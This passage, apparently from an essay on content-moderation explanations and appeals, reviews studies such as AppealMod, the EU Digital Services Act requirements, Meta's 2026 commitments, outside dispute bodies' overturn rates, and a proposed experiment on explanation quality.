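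A counterfactual explanation would tell Latour that her post would have stayed up without the slur. This is probably true, but it would help her get a post past the filter only by leaving out what the man said. To object, she needs to know that the rule has an exception for quotations and whether anybody considered it. A grounded explanation for a slur should therefore mention the exceptions as well as the rule. If a moderator made the final decision, Latour would also need to know how the moderator weighed the software's recommendation, a complication that *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) raises. "Our software flagged it and a moderator confirmed it" doesn't tell her whether the moderator read the whole post.

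### Appeals that could not succeed

The best-known experiment on appeals, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online study where participants faced an unfavourable decision by an automated moderation system. None of the appeal designs improved participants' perceptions of the decision's fairness, the system's accountability and trustworthiness, or their own control.

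The main objection to this result is that participants had no chance of a successful appeal. As Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod*, the scenarios were hypothetical and the outcome stayed unfavourable whatever participants wrote. Someone who appeals and loses has little reason to think better of the system, and the experiment can't show how people feel when an appeal succeeds. But most real appeals fail too. Among the Arab Facebook users in the study by Magdy and colleagues, only about one appeal in twenty got an account restriction lifted, so the experiment may be fairly realistic for the rest.

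An experiment by Lee and colleagues, cited in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), had the opposite result. People working on a group allocation task thought the outcome was fairer when they could correct or appeal it. One obvious difference is that these people had some power over the outcome. Another is that sharing things out in a cooperative group is much friendlier than being accused of hate speech.

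Vaccaro (2020) found in the doctoral dissertation *Configuration and control in social media systems* that settings for controlling a social media system made people more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Sham appeals did not increase satisfaction, perhaps because a rejected appeal is easier to notice than a useless setting.

Some participants in Atreja and colleagues' appeals experiment objected to the aim of moderating content, to the use of automation or to the system's inconsistency. Many asked for a human reviewer, and many didn't know what to write or how to persuade anyone. A grounded explanation could help people who don't know what to write, but it would do little for someone who thinks Facebook shouldn't moderate speech at all. The experiment doesn't test whether explanations help, because the researchers varied the form of the appeal, not the reason for the decision.

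### What people from affected groups want

In June 2020, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine two-hour online workshops where 33 participants designed better ways to contest moderation decisions. Three workshops were for people of colour, three for LGBTQ+ people and three for artists. Each group discussed a real case, and the people of colour discussed Latour's. The participants' designs fell into three types: adding representation, improving communication and designing with compassion.

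Explanations belong under communication, while the other two types concern who helps shape the decisions and how the platform treats people. The dissertation similarly concludes that ordinary users would need substantial help with representation, argument and access before they could influence these systems.

The group was small and mostly young, and nobody built or tested the designs. Still, the workshops paper describes another case that shows why people wanted more than a better message. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account, and he got his name restored. Other people appealed too, but the software kept suspending accounts until the community took the story to the press. Knowing the reason and winning his appeal solved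 only his own problem, much as Douek's criticism of individual review would predict.

Are (2024), in *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, interviewed people who had lost content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, in fields such as activism, sex work, sex education and LGBTQ+ self-expression. They described the appeals as opaque and unjust, and Are uses the image of an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge". Transgender people and sex workers faced particularly high barriers to recovering an account. Are also found that loopholes in the appeals process left room for fraud and scams. These interviews can show where appeals go wrong, but not how often. If software both makes the decision and reviews it, a clear explanation can help the user write a strong appeal, but no person will consider it.

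### A form that asks for more

Unlike the appeals in the 2020 experiment, the ones in the AppealMod trial could succeed. Moderators of a subreddit can ban people from posting there, and Reddit requires them to allow appeals against permanent bans. An angry user can send an appeal in seconds, while a moderator may spend much longer investigating it. Atreja and colleagues designed a bot with Reddit moderators to even this out. The bot answers an appeal by sending a link to a form, and the moderators don't see the appeal until the user has completed it. The form asks users to:

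- describe what they did and the circumstances;
- say whether or how they would act differently in future;
- put the rule they broke into their own words;
- pick, from five sample comments, the ones that the subreddit should allow.

The researchers tested the bot for four months in 2022 in r/pics, a picture-sharing subreddit with more than 29 million members. They took 880 people who appealed and randomly assigned each one to the form or to Reddit's usual process.

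| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

Seven in ten people did not finish the form, although those who did typically took under five minutes. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60% under the usual process, and had much less abuse to read.

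Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form discouraged insincere appeals without reducing the number of successful ones. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The success rate was 11.0% under the usual process and 9.5% with the form. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.5. A loss of 5.5 points would mean that the form halved the number of successful appeals.

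The researchers also trained software on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. People with promising messages were more likely to finish the form, and each increase of 0.1 in the predicted probability of success raised the odds of finishing by 40%. A promising message, however, was one that resembled those the moderators had granted before. Moderators wanted to see that users had reflected on their behaviour, and one said that a user's willingness to follow the rules was enough to lift a ban. Users who appeal in this way are mostly asking for forgiveness. Somebody in Latour's position, banned for quoting a slur, would have to explain how she would behave differently next time, even though she wouldn't.

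The most useful result for explanations comes from the pilot, where 11 of the 34 users who cared enough to finish the appeal form wrote that they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, although the ban message had given a reason. Atreja and colleagues then added a question where users had to copy the reason from the message into the form, but they didn't test whether this improved anyone's appeal. A platform could more kindly show the reason next to the box where the user writes the appeal.

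### Complaining to Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the third and fourth steps as well as the second. Under Article 20, an online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and it can't use software alone to decide those complaints. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up has the same right. Under Article 21, both groups can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

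In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta didn't let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users who appealed couldn't explain why they disagreed or attach evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Irish regulator had passed dozens of user complaints to the investigators, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools.

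The Oversight Board's 2024 advice would have avoided this defect, since the Board said people should be able to supply context that moderators had misread. The defect also makes the quality of the explanation almost irrelevant. Even if Facebook had told Latour exactly which word it objected to and which exception it had considered, she could have pressed a button to disagree, but the reviewer would have seen the same post and slur without her reply. The Greek football commenter would be worse off, because his post doesn't mention his defence, that his sister had also missed a penalty.

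On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box where users can explain their complaint and to let them attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). It must also put the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, where users previously needed 11 to 20. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes both changes as existing requirements of the Digital Services Act (DSA).

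The commitments spare Meta the threat of a fine, and the Commission's view of the appeals remains preliminary. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive adverts and the visibility of political content. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), argues that problems such as unjustified account bans remain unsolved. That seems fair, because a text box lets users state their case but doesn't guarantee that the person reading it will reconsider.

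### What outside reviewers overturn

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body in Dublin, takes cases about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received about 24,000 disputes. More than 12,000 were within its scope and it decided more than 10,000, but it could review the platform's decision in fewer than 3,000 of these, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

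Euronews (2026) reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. Because these appeals came from people who wanted posts taken down, the 70% figure does not measure how often platforms wrongly remove posts like Latour's.

The figure shows that people who report hate speech often have a good case when an independent reviewer looks at it. They have as much use for an explanation as authors do, though the act entitles them to less. The figure isn't an error rate for decisions to leave posts up either, because people bring disputes when they feel strongly that the platform got it wrong, and nobody disputes the many harmless posts that platforms rightly leave alone.

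Newer figures cover all subjects together. From October 2025 to September 2026, the centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59% in its previous report, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Part of the rise may reflect a change in the mix of disputes, since fraud and scams had become the largest category by the second half of the period. The cases range from satire that automated systems removed to homophobic abuse that platforms missed.

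An author whose post has been removed faces an extra obstacle, because the centre can view posts that are still online but needs the platform to supply copies of those that aren't. During the year it asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. A notice that quoted the offending words, rather than only citing "section 3.2", might help, because the user could forward it and the reviewer would have at least that part of the post to judge.

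Users who win a dispute may still gain little. The decisions don't bind the platforms, and Appeals Centre Europe reports poor visibility into how often platforms carry them out. A decision may also come late. Appeals Centre Europe's *Frequently asked questions* allow up to 180 days for complex disputes, by which time restoring a post about an insult in a supermarket is of little use to its author.

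### Counting mistakes from successful appeals

Platforms know how many removals they reverse, which makes successful appeals a tempting measure of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, explain what the number can and can't prove in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a purely theoretical paper. Many people with good cases never appeal, so the count is a poor estimate of all wrongful removals. But each genuine reversal is a mistake that the platform has admitted, so there must be at least that many. This gives a simple test:

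(1 − ε) × reversals ÷ removals > error target

The symbol ε stands for the share of reversals that weren't admissions of a mistake, such as posts restored out of goodwill. If the inequality holds, the platform has missed its target. Suppose it removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals and aims to be wrong no more than 3% of the time. Even if a third of the reversals were made out of goodwill, the platform would have admitted about 31,300 mistakes, or 3.1%, and would still have missed its target.

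The reasoning is sound, but the measure leaves out reversals that happen because an explanation prompted a user to supply missing context. Agarwal and colleagues count a reversal as a mistake only if the second reviewer had the same evidence as the first. If the football commenter gets his comment back by explaining about his sister, he has supplied new evidence, so his case doesn't count. The better a platform's notices are at drawing out such context, the more of its reversals go uncounted. A platform that judged itself only by this number would have no reason to improve its notices, and if total reversals rose after an improvement, the public might wrongly conclude that moderation had got worse.

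### The experiment that nobody has run

No study appears to have tested whether changing the explanation changes how many appeals succeed. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios varied the appeal process and measured participants' opinions. Atreja and colleagues varied the appeal form and counted successful appeals, but both of their groups got the same kind of ban message. Stewart's legal cases allow a comparison between people who had evidence and people who didn't, but nobody assigned them to those groups.

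A platform could run the experiment by randomly sending authors either a bare notice or a grounded explanation. It would also need independent judges to decide whether each removal in a sample was right. Otherwise the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose, for example, that a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly, and that reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful removals that reach them.

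| Notice, and its effect | Appeals over correct removals | Appeals over wrongful removals | All appeals | Wrongful removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 800 |
| Grounded explanation that helps users see mistakes | 9,500 | 2,000 | 11,500 | 1,600 |
| Grounded explanation that only soothes them | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 400 |

Appeals fall by around half with either kind of explanation, so in both cases the platform could claim that its clearer notices had satisfied users. But with one kind the platform corrects twice as many mistakes as before, and with the other it corrects half as many. Counting reversed decisions is enough to tell the two cases apart here, but it wouldn't be if the explanations also made reviewers more lenient, or if the posts removed that month were less hateful than usual. The original posts would then have to be judged again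 to find out which removals were mistakes.

Meta has until the end of March 2027 to let EU users of Facebook and Instagram explain in writing why they disagree with a moderation decision. If it published monthly figures for hate speech reversals from before and after the change, outsiders could roughly estimate how much these explanations affect the outcome. To measure the effect of giving users better reasons for a decision, Meta would also have to change its notices, and do so for only some users.
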